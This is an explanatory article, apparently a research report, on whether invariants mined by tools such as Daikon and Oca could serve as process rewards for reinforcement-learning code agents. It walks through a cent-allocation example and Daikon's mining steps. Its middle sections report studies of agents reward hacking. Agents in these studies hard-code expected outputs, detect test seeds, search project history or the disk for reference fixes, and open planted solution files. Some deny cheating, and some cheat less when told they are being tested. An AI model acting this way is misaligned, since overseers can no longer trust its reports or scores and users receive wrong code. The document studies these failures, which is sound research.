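# Can mined program invariants serve as process rewards for code agents?

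## What are mined invariants, and what would it mean to reward an agent with them?

A program invariant is a property that holds every time a running program reaches a certain point in its code. For example, a list is always sorted at that point, or an index never exceeds the length of its array. Programmers constantly rely on such properties but seldom write them down, so since the late 1990s researchers have built tools that run a program, observe the values it computes and report the properties that no run contradicted. A property found this way is called a mined invariant. Much of the literature calls it a "likely invariant", because a handful of runs cannot prove that a property always holds. Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (2001), in *Dynamically discovering likely program invariants to support program evolution*, tested their tool on textbook programs with known invariants, and it recovered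 those invariants.

A code agent is a language model that works on a software project by itself, reading and editing files and running the code. Developers often train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score usually depends on whether the finished code passes a set of tests. Mined invariants could be another source of reward because a program can check them while the agent is still working. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a code agent by reinforcement learning on mined invariants, so the available evidence comes from invariant mining, program repair and other kinds of step-by-step reward.

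### Properties of a running program

The function `allocate(total, weights)` divides a whole number of cents in proportion to a list of weights. Suppose that someone has recorded three calls to it:

| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| `allocate(100, [1, 1])` | `[50, 50]` |
| `allocate(90, [1, 2])` | `[30, 60]` |
| `allocate(60, [1, 2, 3])` | `[10, 20, 30]` |

A *trace* records the values and calls that occur while a program runs. For the second call, it contains `total = 90` and `weights = [1, 2]` when the function starts, and `[30, 60]` when it returns. A *program point* is a place in the code where a tool checks a property, usually the entry or exit of a function, so `allocate` has two. A *precondition* is a property that holds at entry, for instance that the weights add up to more than zero. If they added up to zero, the function would divide by zero. A *postcondition* holds at exit, for instance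 that the shares add up to `total`.

Both properties hold for the three recorded calls, so a mining tool could report them. It could also report that the shares never get smaller from left to right, which is true of all three results. That property is a *false invariant*, meaning that it held on the observed runs but does not hold for every correct execution. For example, `allocate(90, [2, 1])` should return `[60, 30]`, but none of the recorded calls had a larger weight before a smaller one. Real tools also report false invariants. In *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*, Ernst, Perkins and colleagues (2007) ran their miner, Daikon, on a small class that implements a stack. Daikon reported that the elements on the stack are never null (Java's marker for "no object"). The class doesn't require this, but the test program had never pushed a null.

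A *monitor* is code that checks a property during execution and reports it as held, violated or never reached. A monitor for the sum of the shares would run when `allocate` returns, add up the returned list and compare the result with `total`. Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg (2026), in *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection*, built a miner called Oca in which a language model proposes properties and the project's own test suite exercises them. For one method in Spring, a widely used Java framework, Oca found that a value already of the right type is returned unchanged, which is part of the method's semantics. Oca counts a property as held only if its check ran at least once and never came out false, and an error during the check counts as false.

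The condition that the check ran at least once would be important for a reward. If an edit stops the program from calling `allocate`, no monitor on that function can fail. A scheme that counted the absence of failures as success would reward the agent for removing the call.

### A code agent at work

*SWE-Master (2026)* describes an agent's work as a loop. At each step the model receives the history so far, then produces some reasoning and one action to navigate the project, edit a file or run something. The environment returns the output, and the loop repeats until the agent submits its work or reaches a step limit. The agent in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay (2026)* has only five tools, which let it view up to 200 lines of a file, replace a range of lines, run a shell command, run the project's tests, and submit. Submitting ends the attempt and triggers a set of held-out tests. According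 to *daVinci-Dev (2026)*, agents typically locate the relevant files, read them, edit, test and revise, though they repeat and interleave these steps.

Suppose a bug report says that `allocate(100, [1, 1, 1])` returns `[33, 33, 33]`, which loses a cent. The agent opens the file and finds that the function rounds every share down. This didn't affect the three recorded calls because every share in them was a whole number. The agent runs the call from the report to reproduce the bug, then edits the function to give the leftover cent to the first share. It runs the call again, gets `[34, 33, 33]`, and submits.

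In reinforcement learning, the *policy* is the model seen as a rule for choosing the next action. After reading the file, the policy might run the failing call with probability 0.7 and start editing straight away with probability 0.3. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, which *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) defines as everything from receiving the issue to submitting a solution. The five actions in the example make up one rollout, which produces the patch (the lines added and deleted).

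An *outcome reward* is given once, for the final result. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward for passing all tests as the standard recipe for software agents. It defines this reward as a product of test results, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so a single failed test makes the reward 0. The patch that yields `[34, 33, 33]` gets 1 if it passes every hidden test and 0 otherwise. A *process reward* scores intermediate steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a sum of scores, one for each step given everything up to that point. For example, the agent might get 0.2 when its edit makes the three shares add up to 100.

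Outcome rewards dominate in practice. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) lists seven systems for automated software engineering under outcome rewards and two under process rewards. One likely reason is the human labour that process rewards can require. Early work on process feedback for language models dealt with mathematics, where people had to judge each line of a solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) saw no simple way to automate that judgement and collected 800,000 step labels from people. Automating it is easier for programs than for proofs written in English, because a machine can run the code after any edit and record what happens.

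### Paying for properties that hold

The proposal is to mine properties from runs of a program, check them with monitors after each of the agent's edits, and pay the agent for those that hold. Take three properties that a miner could extract from the recorded calls, and apply them to the call in the bug report:

| Mined property | Three recorded calls | Before the fix: `[33, 33, 33]` | After the fix: `[34, 33, 33]` |
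|---|---|---|---|
| The shares add up to `total` | held | violated | held |
| There are as many shares as weights | held | held | held |
| The shares never get smaller from left to right | held | held | violated |

The monitor on the sum catches the bug on a new input, even though it was mined from runs in which the bug never showed. But if each property that holds earns an equal reward, the agent scores two out of three both before and after the fix, because the fix satisfies the sum property but breaks the false invariant. An agent that gave the spare cent to the last share would get `[33, 33, 34]` and a full score, although nothing in the bug report favours that choice. If the monitors ran only on the three recorded calls, all of them would hold both before and after the fix, so the repair would not change the reward.

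Two existing designs have nearly the same structure as a reward based on mined invariants. *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (Zhang, 2025) computes a reward after every step from the problems found by a compiler or a code editor's analysis engine. Its main term is the drop in the number of reported problems, so an edit that takes a file from five errors to two earns three times a fixed weight. CodeLift (Xu and colleagues) takes a snapshot of the project whenever the agent runs its own tests, scores each snapshot with the hidden tests, and uses the scores to adjust the credit given to the preceding actions. Mined monitors would replace the compiler's findings or the hidden tests. Mined invariants are less certain than type errors, which follow from the rules of the language, because they are guesses based on a limited set of recorded runs.

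This is a reason to expect mined invariants to supplement a test reward rather than replace it. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks (2026)* similarly recommends, for code generation in general, using process rewards to fill in a sparse signal and keeping them aligned with the final tests.

### Monitors on the program and monitors on the agent

A monitor can also watch the agent instead of the program. A *program monitor* checks values inside the running software, such as the sum of the shares when `allocate` returns. An *action monitor* checks the agent's actions, such as whether it read the file before editing it. An agent can write a correct or incorrect function whether or not it passes the action monitor's checks.

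Action monitors have already been used as a training reward. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) wrote rules about the order, number and arguments of an agent's tool calls, and scored each attempt by the weighted share of rules it satisfied. They then trained a small model on a reward that was half this score, a quarter answer correctness and a quarter similarity to a reference sequence of calls. On types of task held out from training, accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and rule compliance by 17.5. However, the tasks were artificial chains of arithmetic tools, and the researchers derived the rules from a correct procedure they knew in advance, which few software repairs have.

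*Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) scores code agents with a handwritten points scheme but does not train a model on it. The scheme gives 0.10 for at least two searches or file reads before the first edit and 0.25 for running a test within five steps of an edit, and subtracts 0.15 for five edits in a row. The agents' scores on recorded attempts at real GitHub issues do not match their success rates well. The agent with the best score, 0.600, resolved 40.7% of its tasks, while a Claude 4 agent resolved 59.0% and scored only 0.345. The Claude 4 agent got no credit for testing after edits, but it may well have run its tests through the shell, where the scheme's pattern did not detect them.

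Action monitors can also be mined. *Automata from Agent Traces (2026)* extracts small state machines from records of what agents did and uses them to predict failure and stop attempts early when they are likely to fail. A mined monitor can therefore watch either the agent's actions or the program's state. The question of using mined invariants as rewards mainly concerns program monitors, which check properties of the software's state inferred from its runs. Results on action monitors are indirect evidence, because they suggest that a model can learn from a reward made of many small rule checks.

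### Richer, and harder to game

Two claims make the proposal attractive, and they need different evidence.

One claim is that the reward would be more informative per rollout. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, and often less in practice. Many training methods sample a group of rollouts on the same task and compare each one's reward with the rest of the group. If every rollout fails, every reward is 0 and, as Xu and colleagues point out, the model learns nothing from the comparison. Three monitors that each hold or fail can produce eight different patterns, so they could distinguish a failed attempt that at least conserves the cents from one that returns a list of the wrong length. To test this claim, one would measure how often the monitors' results differ between rollouts, whether higher-scoring rollouts are closer to correct, and whether the trained model solves more tasks.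 Variety alone is not enough, since Xu and colleagues also trained an agent on the plain share of tests passed, a finer-grained reward than pass or fail, and its performance collapsed early in training.

The other claim is that the reward would be harder to game. *Reward hacking* means earning the reward without doing what the task intended, for example by hard-coding the answers that the tests expect. The argument is that monitors check values inside the program on every call, so an agent would have more to fake. This is reasonable, but it runs against the general expectation about process rewards, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes as giving denser feedback but being easier to hack. *VeriGate (2026)* attributes this weakness to process rewards usually coming from a second trained model, whose judgement can be biased or badly calibrated. That objection does not apply to a monitor,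 which evaluates a fixed expression, but the reward still depends on the quality of the checker. *VeriGate* calls outcome rewards hard to hack only when the verifier is trustworthy, and mined properties have not yet been shown to be trustworthy. Counting informative rollouts does not show whether the reward can be hacked, so testing this requires optimising code against the monitors and then inspecting the code that scores highly for errors.

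An early result from mathematics suggests that step-level feedback can reduce reasoning errors with little effect on the success rate. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found that models trained only on final answers got the final answer wrong about as often as models trained to imitate full human solutions (23.5% against 22.3%). But among solutions with a correct final answer, at least 12.4% contained a faulty step when reinforcement learning had targeted the final answer directly, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method.

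## What goes wrong when only the final tests are rewarded?

A reward based only on the final tests has two separate faults. It gives a single result for a rollout that may contain dozens of actions, so it provides little information about which of them helped. It also rewards wrong code that passes the tests. Perfect tests would fix only the second fault, because a long failed rollout would still receive a single 0.

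### One result for a whole rollout

Training methods that compare the rollouts in a group turn each reward into an *advantage*:

advantage = reward of the rollout − average reward of the group

Training makes every action in a rollout more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. An advantage of zero leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Suppose that the hidden tests for the `allocate` bug include a call with two spare cents, `allocate(101, [1, 1, 1])`, and expect `[34, 34, 33]`. Four rollouts on this task might end as follows:

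| Rollout | What the edit does | Result of the call | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gives all spare cents to the first share | `[35, 33, 33]` | 0 | 0 |
| B | Rounds each share to the nearest cent | `[34, 34, 34]` | 0 | 0 |
| C | Changes only a comment | `[33, 33, 33]` | 0 | 0 |
| D | Leaves a syntax error in the file | none | 0 | 0 |

Rollout A is one small change away from a correct fix, and rollout D has broken the program. Both get a reward of 0, as do the other two rollouts, so the group average is also 0 and the model learns nothing from any of the four.

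This happens often on hard tasks. If the agent solves a task with probability *p*, a group of eight rollouts contains no success with probability (1 − *p*)⁸. That is 66% of groups for a task the agent solves 5% of the time, and 92% for one it solves 1% of the time. Easy tasks have a similar problem, because a group in which every rollout succeeds also has no differences to learn from. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, looked for tasks whose reward varied between repeated rollouts, reasoning that tasks an agent always solves or always fails teach little. Choosing tasks this way saves computation, but it discards those the agent cannot yet solve, where a reward for partial progress would be most useful.

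A success in the group helps only partly. If rollout D had passed, the average reward would be 0.25, so D would have an advantage of 0.75 and the other three −0.25 each. Every action in D would get 0.75, including any reading of irrelevant files. Every action in A would get −0.25, even though A found the right function and reproduced the bug. Working out which actions deserve the credit is the *credit assignment* problem. The errors tend to cancel over many groups, since agents read irrelevant files in failed rollouts too, but this takes a lot of rollouts, and each rollout of a code agent is slow and expensive.

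### Weak tests

Wrong code can pass because the tests are weak and let through an honest but incomplete fix, or because the agent exploits the scoring, for example by recognising the test's inputs or finding a copy of the answer. If the only hidden test for `allocate` were the call from the bug report, rollout A would pass by luck. An agent that wrote "if the total is 100, return `[34, 33, 33]`" would be exploiting the test. Long before language models, researchers in automated program repair found that honest but incomplete fixes could pass weak tests, and they call this test overfitting.

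*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often tests let wrong patches through. The audit, published in June 2026 and heavily revised by November, starts with 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real GitHub issues with hidden tests. For each task, a language model acting as an attacker received the issue, the tests that a fix must pass and the first 30 lines of the reference patch. It then proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan ran the patches in which the attacker was most confident.

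An attacker that tries to write a wrong patch sometimes writes a correct one, so passing the tests was not enough to make a patch an exploit. When Rajan withheld the reference patch from a newer attacker, 31% of its passing patches matched the reference patch. A second model therefore wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and a patch counted as an exploit only if at least one result differed from the reference patch's.

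With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%) had at least one such patch. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share averaged 57.8% over three runs, or 32.0% when the attacker could not see the reference patch. One patch to Astropy, an astronomy library, checked which function had called it and behaved differently only inside two of the tests. Some of the other patches may be valid alternatives, since two correct fixes can produce different results on an input that the issue doesn't describe. In 21.8% of tasks, Sonnet 5.5's patches behaved differently from the reference patch on inputs that the issue did describe.

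*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports a similar weakness in command-line tasks. Three models told to cheat passed without solving the task in 409 of 1,860 cases (22%).

These figures describe what the tests permit when a model sets out to beat them. Rajan also examined recorded rollouts from three public training sets, where the tests had already decided which attempts to keep or reward. The procedure was the same comparison with the reference patch, followed by a model's review of the differences that concerned the issue:

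| Training set | Passing rollouts compared | Judged to be wrong fixes |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 60 (6.9%) |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 26 (5.4%) |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | 9 (2.3%) |

The percentages for SWE-smith and R2E-Gym exclude patches that matched the reference fix exactly, so the share of wrong fixes among all passing rollouts is somewhat lower. Some of the wrong fixes in SWE-smith look like exploitation. One detected the random seeds used in the tests and returned answers from a hard-coded table. Others look like ordinary mistakes, such as a registry that loaded only 400 of its 589 entries. In Open-SWE-Traces, seven of the nine wrong fixes were partial or broke something else. The other two did not address the issue but still earned the full reward, because the tests checked only unrelated work that the developers had included in the same change.

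A further pass over the SWE-smith data brought the number of wrong fixes to 324. For 290 of them (90%), Rajan obtained a test and confirmed by running it that it passes on the reference patch and fails on the wrong one. All nine wrong fixes from Open-SWE-Traces also have such a test. So an ordinary test can expose most of these errors. Each of these tests targets a wrong patch the audit had already found, but a reward has to catch wrong patches nobody has seen yet.

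The rates are less certain than the tests. Language models judged which training patches were wrong, and no person checked their decisions. The share of SWE-smith rollouts judged wrong was 6.4% when two model reviewers had to agree and 10.5% when one was enough. The 2.3% is a lower bound, and the rate would be 4.4% if every case flagged by only one of the model screens were wrong. The choice of method matters even more. Rajan confirmed 0.9% of passing patches as wrong on the public leaderboard of DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. TestJack, another audit that Rajan cites, generated new tests for each passing DeepSWE run it examined and refuted 43.5% of those runs. The two audits covered different models and runs, but they also used very different standards for calling a patch wrong.

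### Can a model judge catch the errors?

Rajan's results are discouraging for one version of an obvious remedy, which is to have a language model read the code and judge whether it is right. In the audit, a model predicted whether a newly written test would block a given exploit. It predicted success 92 times, and running the code could settle 61 of those predictions, of which 30 were wrong. In 14 of the 30, the test failed on the reference patch, so it would have rejected correct work. In the other 16, the test passed on both the reference patch and the exploit, so it blocked nothing. When Rajan first discarded every test that failed on the reference patch, 16 of 42 predictions were still wrong. In the run without this filter, the model classified seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but running the code confirmed only one.

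Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) got better results in *EvilGenie*. They gave agents programming problems in which cheating was easy, and found that a model judge was highly effective at spotting unambiguous cases and that held-out tests added very little. The two results are compatible, because it is much easier to notice that a program contains a list of expected answers than to predict what an unfamiliar test will do when it runs. Mined invariants would mostly have to help with the less obvious errors.

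It is also unclear how much weak tests damage training. Rajan makes no claim about this, but cites two sources. In a preregistered experiment on short Python problems, leaky tests made a difference of only 0.20 points on held-out problems. Arctic-SWE, a project that strengthened the tests in three training sets, reports gains. The short problems may understate the harm for agents that work on whole repositories, where there is more room to cheat.

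### Agents that look for the answer

Weak tests would be a problem even with an honest agent, but agents also cheat on purpose. In June 2025, the evaluation group METR described models that exploited bugs in its scoring code or subverted a task's set-up to get impossibly high scores (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*). When asked, the models disavowed such strategies, so ignorance of what the user wanted doesn't explain the behaviour.

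Gui tested whether models search for an existing answer when a problem is hard. Gui chose 20 tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel, to be hard enough to provoke cheating. The models could read the code but not change it. Gui had cut off the network and removed later versions of the code from each project's history, so there was no answer to find. Nearly every model still looked for one. The models usually tried an honest solution first, then searched the project's history for the developers' fix. In some runs they also searched the version-control system's raw storage or the whole disk. No model looked for an existing answer on two of the less difficult tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8, the baseline, almost never did on any task. Gui did not test OpenAI's GPT models.

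Gui interprets the searches as a shortcut that models learned in training environments where the answer had leaked. That is plausible, but the study observed finished models and did not vary their training. Its counts also depend on which commands are considered suspicious. For one task, involving a build system failure, Gui accepts that looking through installed packages was probably ordinary engineering.

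*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) avoids most of this ambiguity by planting the answer. It adds a folder with the reference solution and the tests to each of 89 command-line tasks, and software records any access to those files. With no warning in the prompt, five models opened them in 22.7% to 47.7% of runs. A general instruction to avoid unintended solutions reduced the rate for four of the models, to between 11.8% and 25.0%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 47.7% to 59.8%. Models cheated more on harder tasks. The true rates of cheating could be higher, because the software detected only the use of planted shortcuts. However, opening a file is not always deceptive. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them.

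With this general warning in place, half of the first hacks came within the first quarter of the run. Such early hacks make credit assignment harder. If an agent copies the answer early and then passes the tests, an outcome reward reinforces both the copying and all the ordinary work that follows.

The wording of the task also matters. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before agents could see any teammate's work, 33% cheated. An outcome reward applies the same rule during training by rewarding work that passes the tests.

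### Do the newest models still cheat?

In July 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. More encouraging results had appeared by December, when *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the seven models with the lowest cheating rates in a new test all came from those two companies.

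The December figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety. It covers 20 models and reports how often agents cheat on what it calls ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of two models from November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal gives some of the other results: 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 14.1% for the older Claude Opus 5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The improvement is therefore real for some developers' models but far from universal. The estimates are also imprecise, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

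These rates aren't directly comparable with those of the coding studies, because Gray Swan's scenarios include other kinds of behavior, such as an agent freeing disk space by deleting a file another team still needs. Results also vary widely among coding tests. When Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two other benchmarks, the models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks in one and at most 2% in the other.

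Low cheating rates may also partly reflect a model's awareness of being tested. In a LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) described an environment with a planted shortcut that Claude Fable 5.2 took in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). These results come from a single environment, and peralice calls them very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also exploited a real flaw in the scoring of a published command-line task, which suggests that the low average does not extend to every kind of cheating.

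A more honest model would not make the tests reliable. The registry loaded only 400 of 589 entries because of a mistake that an honest agent could also make, and a training run would reward that mistake however the model behaves in Gray Swan's scenarios.

### What a replacement has to improve

To address the sparse reward, a process reward has to distinguish failed rollouts by how close they are to a correct fix. In the group of four above, a monitor on the sum of the shares would show that the property held in rollout A, was violated in B and C, and was never reached in D. The model could then learn from the differences within the group. Stronger tests that still end in a single pass or fail could not provide this information, so this is where mined invariants have the clearest opportunity to help.

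Better tests are an alternative to mined invariants for catching wrong patches. The hardening method in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* repeatedly attacks and repairs the scoring code. Rajan reports that it cut Claude Opus 5's success rate at attacking a set of command-line tasks from 69.9% to 12.1%. Mined invariants would have to catch errors that tests of this quality miss, or catch the same errors with fewer resources.

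Mined invariants would not help against an agent that finds and copies the reference patch, because the copied code is correct and so every true invariant holds. The remedy is to keep the answer out of the agent's environment or to monitor the agent's actions as well as the program.

Some existing tests already reject correct solutions, and any added check must avoid doing the same. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, in which the tests for at least 59.4% of tasks rejected correct solutions. Because few passing patches are wrong, even a check with a low error rate can reject more correct patches than wrong ones. At the 2.3% rate in Open-SWE-Traces, 1,000 passing rollouts would include 23 wrong patches. A set of monitors that caught all 23 but also failed 5% of the 977 correct patches would reject about 49 correct ones, more than twice the number of wrong ones.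 Deducting only a little reward for each violation would reduce the harm, but it would still push the agent away from correct code more often than from incorrect code.

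## How are invariants mined from runs and checked during execution?

Most invariant miners generate many candidate properties, run the program, and drop every candidate that a run violates. The result therefore depends on which properties the miner can express and which inputs the runs include. Daikon, which Arvan and colleagues describe as the most widely used tool of its kind, generates candidates from a fixed list of patterns. Newer tools use a language model to generate candidates.

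### Recording values

Daikon starts by *instrumenting* the program, which means adding instructions that write out the values of variables when a method starts and when it returns. These values form a trace, which all of Daikon's later steps rely on. Daikon also keeps the entry values available at exit so it can compare a result with the arguments that produced it.

Local variables do not appear in the trace because, according to the Daikon user manual, the tool's instrumenters record only what is visible from outside a procedure. If `allocate` kept the number of spare cents in a local variable, Daikon could not mine a property about it. The manual's workaround is to add a call to a dummy procedure with the variables of interest as arguments.

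Daikon then computes further values from the recorded ones, known as *derived variables*. For a list of numbers, these include its length, its sum, and its smallest and largest elements. Some of the values for the three recorded calls are:

| Call | `total` | Number of weights | Sum of weights | Shares | Sum of shares | Smallest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `allocate(100, [1, 1])` | 100 | 2 | 2 | `[50, 50]` | 100 | 50 |
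| `allocate(90, [1, 2])` | 90 | 2 | 3 | `[30, 60]` | 90 | 30 |
| `allocate(60, [1, 2, 3])` | 60 | 3 | 6 | `[10, 20, 30]` | 60 | 10 |

### Proposing and discarding candidates

A *template* is a property with gaps for variables and constants, such as *x* = *a*, *x* ≥ *a*, *x* < *y*, *y* = *ax* + *b*, or "the elements of *x* are in ascending order". By 2007, Ernst and colleagues had given Daikon 75 types of property and 25 types of derived variable. Daikon tries each template on every suitable variable, pair or triple. It treats derived variables like any others, so it can produce "the sum of the shares equals `total`" from the template *x* = *y*.

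After the first call, the surviving candidates include "`total` is 100", "all shares are equal" and "there are two weights". The second call contradicts the first two, and the third call contradicts "there are two weights". Daikon stops checking a candidate as soon as one sample contradicts it. Most candidates fail early, so they add little to the running time.

Daikon works out the constants in a template from the data. A lower bound is simply the smallest value so far, so the bound on `total` falls from 100 to 90 and then to 60. A straight line needs two samples to fix *a* and *b*, and every later sample tests it. The three calls happen to satisfy this one:

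`total` = 120 − 10 × (sum of weights)

The right-hand side comes to 100, 90 and 60, matching the recorded values. The formula makes no sense as a description of `allocate`, but elimination alone cannot remove it until a run violates it.

### Removing redundant properties

Daikon leaves out properties that follow from others. For example, the sum of the shares equals `total` on every call, so Daikon keeps "`total` is at least 60" and omits "the sum of the shares is at least 60". It also omits that the first weight is positive, because that weight is always 1. Ernst and colleagues report that such shortcuts reduce the number of properties to check by 99%.

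Removing redundant properties does not cause monitoring to miss any violations, because a run that breaks a redundant property must also break at least one of the properties that imply it. Removing them would still affect a reward that scored each property separately, because an agent could otherwise be rewarded several times for the same fact.

Removing redundant invariants can also discard a valid property because a false one implies it. No share should be negative, but Daikon would report the tighter bound, that every share is at least 10. It would report a bound of 0 only if a run included a share of 0. The documentation for Daikon's companion tools describes a filter for uninteresting bounds, which by default are those with constants other than −1, 0, 1 and 2. The filter would remove the bound of 10 but leave no invariant that rules out negative shares.

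### Testing for coincidence

With only a few samples, many properties survive by luck. Daikon therefore estimates how likely a property would be to appear in random data, and reports it only if this probability is small. In 2001, Ernst and colleagues illustrated the test with the property that a variable is never 0. Suppose that the variable's observed range covers *r* whole numbers, including 0, and that each is equally likely. One sample avoids 0 with probability 1 − 1/*r*, so the probability that *s* samples all avoid it is

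(1 − 1/*r*)^*s*

If *r* is 10, the probability that three samples are all nonzero by chance is 0.9³, or about 0.73, so three nonzero samples are no evidence of a rule. Ernst and colleagues used a limit of 0.01 in their article. Getting below that limit takes 44 samples if *r* is 10 and 459 if *r* is 100.

Other templates have their own rules. For *x* < *y*, the manual gives a confidence of 1 − 1/2^*n* after *n* samples, and the default setting requires more than 0.99. Three samples give 0.875 and seven give 0.992. For example, the three recorded calls are therefore too few for Daikon to report that the smallest share is less than `total`.

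Ernst and colleagues point out that passing this test does not make a property likely to be true. If a project's tests always list the weights in ascending order, a thousand such tests will make ascending shares look less and less like a coincidence, but the property will still be false. Many candidates can also pass by chance. If a million candidates each had a 1% chance of surviving on random data, about 10,000 would get through. Ernst and colleagues therefore recommended a much stricter limit for practical use, although the manual's default of 0.99 corresponds to the limit in their article.

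### What Daikon finds for `allocate`

Suppose that the project's tests make many more calls like the three above, always with totals of at least 60 cents, shares of at least 10 cents and weights in ascending order. The formula with 120 in it would soon fail, but the following properties would survive. The list includes "no share is negative", which Daikon would leave implicit in the bound of 10:

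| Mined property | Valid? | A correct call that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The shares add up to `total` | yes | none |
| There is one share per weight | yes | none |
| No share is negative | yes, if `total` and the weights cannot be negative | none |
| `total` is at least 60 | no | `allocate(5, [1, 4])` returns `[1, 4]` |
| Every share is at least 10 | no | `allocate(5, [1, 4])` returns `[1, 4]` |
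| The shares are in ascending order | no | `allocate(90, [2, 1])` returns `[60, 30]` |

In the original Daikon experiments, Ernst and colleagues ran the tool on a textbook program that sums an array, using 100 random arrays of 7 to 13 elements. Daikon reported the intended property, that the result equals the sum of the array. It also reported that the length is always between 7 and 13, which is a fact about the test inputs. The length property disappeared when the researchers drew the lengths and values from a different distribution.

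The list for `allocate` omits the function's main property, that the shares are proportional to the weights. Proportionality relates four quantities (a share, its weight, `total` and the sum of the weights), and Daikon's templates relate at most three. The closest property a template can express is "the first share equals `total` divided by the sum of the weights", which holds on the recorded calls only because the first weight is always 1. A function that returned `[10, 90]` for `allocate(100, [1, 1])` would satisfy all six properties in the table.

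### Letting a language model propose the candidates

Oca, the miner that Arvan and colleagues released in October 2026, can go beyond templates. For each method entry and exit, it gives a language model the method's code, the variables in scope and a description of the surrounding class. In the main experiments, it asked the model for up to five Boolean expressions each time. These expressions can call the project's own methods and relate any number of variables.

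The context given to the model affects which properties it proposes. Arvan and colleagues got the most surviving properties when they described the class. When they instead supplied examples of recorded arguments and results, the model sometimes proposed properties based on incidental values in those examples, an error similar to Daikon's bound of 60.

For `allocate`, the model might propose that the first two shares are in the same ratio as their weights:

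`result[0] * weights[1] == result[1] * weights[0]`

All three recorded calls satisfy this expression, but it is a false invariant. The repaired function returns `[34, 33, 33]` for three equal weights, so equal weights can get unequal shares. A correct version would allow for rounding, for example by requiring each share to be within one cent of its exact value. A language model can propose properties that Daikon cannot express, but runs are still needed to rule out the wrong versions. The three recorded calls don't rule out this one because none of them involves rounding.

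Before running anything, Oca discards candidate expressions that are always true, mention unknown variables or do not compile. It also rejects Java features that could cause side effects or endless loops, including lambdas and streams, the usual ways to process a whole list within one expression. So in practice, Oca could check the sum of the shares only if the project already had a method for adding up a list, whereas Daikon has sums built in.

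Oca then inserts each remaining candidate into the program inside a *probe*, a small piece of code that works as follows:

1. If Oca has disabled the candidate, or another check is already running on the same thread, skip the check.
2. Otherwise evaluate the expression, counting an error as false.
3. If the result is false, record the candidate as falsified and disable it.

The project's test suite runs with these probes in place. Daikon can normally work from a saved trace because its templates need only a limited set of values. An arbitrary expression might depend on any part of the program's state, and the full state is far too large to record. Checking expressions inside the running program avoids recording it, but the checks can then interfere with the program.

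**Side effects.** Suppose a candidate tests the first weight by removing it from the list and comparing it with 1. The comparison would succeed on all three calls, but each check would also shorten the caller's list. Oca looks for tests that newly fail once the probes are in place. It doesn't try to prove in advance that an expression is harmless, because the available tools would reject too many harmless ones. When a test newly fails, Oca uses *delta debugging*, which reruns the test with different subsets of the candidates until it finds a small set that causes the failure. Oca then disables that set and reruns the tests to confirm the cause. If no test examines the list after the call, the side effect goes unnoticed. Using such a monitor in a reward could make a correct edit look wrong.

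**Nested checks.** A candidate might call `allocate` again to confirm that it returns the same result twice. The second call would reach the same probe, which would call `allocate` again, causing endless recursion. Step 1 prevents this. It also keeps other valid candidates from failing when a check calls a method with arguments the program would never use.

A candidate can also call a method that never finishes. Oca stops a run that prints nothing for too long or exceeds its time budget, and disables the candidate it was evaluating. It then restarts with twice the budget, up to a limit, so that a run that is slow but not stuck has a chance to finish.

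### Mining the order of calls

Daikon and Oca mostly describe values at a single point in the program. Other miners learn the order in which a program may call certain methods, and usually express it as a *finite automaton*, a set of states with rules for which calls lead from one state to another.

Suppose that the project containing `allocate` also has a ledger with the methods `open`, `post` and `close`, and that the recorded runs use it in three ways:

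- `open`, `close`
- `open`, `post`, `close`
- `open`, `post`, `post`, `close`

*Adversarial Specification Mining* (Kang and Lo, 2020) describes *k-tails*, the classic algorithm for learning a state machine from sequences of calls. It first combines the sequences into a tree, where sequences with the same beginning share a path. It then merges states that allow the same possible next *k* calls.

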